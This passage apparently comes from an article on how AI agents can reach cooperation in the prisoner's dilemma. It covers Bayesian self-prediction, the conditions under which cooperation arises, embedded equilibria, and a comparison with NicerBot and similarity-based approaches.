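Suppose α is 0.25. Both agents defect in the first round. If 70 per cent of the policies in the pool would also have defected, Bayes' rule raises w to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.7), or about 0.32. This is still too low for cooperation, so both defect again. If 60 per cent of the pool would have defected in both rounds, w rises to about 0.36, and the agents cooperate from the third round on.

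They might never reach this point if too many policies in the pool keep defecting against a defector. If m is the share that would do so forever, w can't rise above α/(α + (1 − α)m), and the agents eventually cooperate only if

**α > m/(2 + m).**

For m = 0.5, α must exceed 0.2. In the original example, the benefit of cooperation is only twice what the cooperator gives up, so the condition becomes α > m/(1 + m) and the threshold for m = 0.5 rises to one third.

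An agent with α above one third cooperates from the start. Against DefectBot, it loses 1 in the first round, learns that it isn't facing a copy and defects from then on. CooperateBot's moves always match the agent's, so the agent grows more confident that CooperateBot is a copy and never exploits it. If one of two real copies defected by accident, their cooperation would end for good, because copies that don't randomise should never make different moves.

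### Embedded equilibrium

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also drops Nash equilibrium's assumption that the other players' choices stay fixed when one player changes its own. In an **embedded equilibrium**, no player could do better by acting differently, given how the others' choices would change with its own, and all players have the same beliefs about those changes. In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, these beliefs may differ between players, as long as they are consistent with what actually happens.

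Such an account has to cover actions that no one takes. If two copies always cooperate, their past moves can't show what one would do if the other defected. The theory handles this by giving deviations a tiny probability and letting it shrink toward zero. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.999 and both defect with probability 0.001. Then if one player defects, so does the other, however small the probability of defection becomes. A player therefore expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

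This conclusion depends on the assumption that the rare defections coincide. If only a share s of one player's defections coincide with the other's, the expected payoff from defecting is 4 − 3s, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if s is at least one third. Two players who always cooperate never observe anything that would reveal s. A causal decision theorist would set s to 0, so the formalism makes the old disagreement more precise but does not settle it.

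In repeated games where everyone sees every move, these agents provably end up as close as desired to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all start with the same beliefs, their behaviour also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Neither result guarantees cooperation. In the example above, the agents defect forever when α is too low, and this is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

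The proofs need two assumptions. The first, called a grain of truth, is that each agent initially gives nonzero probability to the universe it is actually in, including the other agents and their beliefs about it. This is hard to satisfy, and the theory relies on idealised devices such as reflective oracles to do so. The second, called a grain of uncertainty, is that an agent never rules out any of its own actions in advance.

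If the agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, the concept of subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little, because any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never try one and find out otherwise.

The argument for a high α is based on simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives more weight to shorter descriptions. The paper proves that an agent with such beliefs always sees some connection between its own policy and its surroundings. However, the connection to a particular opponent could still be too weak for cooperation, and its strength depends on the language used to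 write the descriptions.

### What each approach requires

| | What the agents need | What leads to full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Small bias | Accurate predictions of each other, and a designer who knows which move is cooperative | It is the only fixed point |
| Similarity signal | A reliable measure of difference, and designers who choose matching policies | The designers must pick it from many equilibria |
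| Self-prediction | Hypotheses that include the agent itself, and enough belief that the other is similar | It has the best predicted payoff |

These requirements matter most when the agents come from designers who haven't spoken to each other. Two NicerBots with ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 cooperate fully if they predict each other accurately. In the threshold example, if the designers chose 0.6 and 0.8, their policies would cooperate with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and get payoffs of 2.4 and 1.6. Both designers wanted more cooperation than that, but their policies respond to their difference from each other as well as to the noise.

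NicerBot can also cooperate with an opponent that reasons in a completely different way, as long as the opponent's behaviour responds to NicerBot's. A self-predicting agent can do this only if it believes that the opponent's choice depends on its own. Similarity is one reason to believe this, but there are others. If the agent knows that a dissimilar opponent is predicting it accurately, its own cooperation is still evidence that the opponent will cooperate. For example, against a proportional NicerBot with ε = 0.05, cooperating raises the agent's predicted probability that the opponent cooperates from 0.05 to 1, far more than the increase of one third that the agent needs to cooperate.
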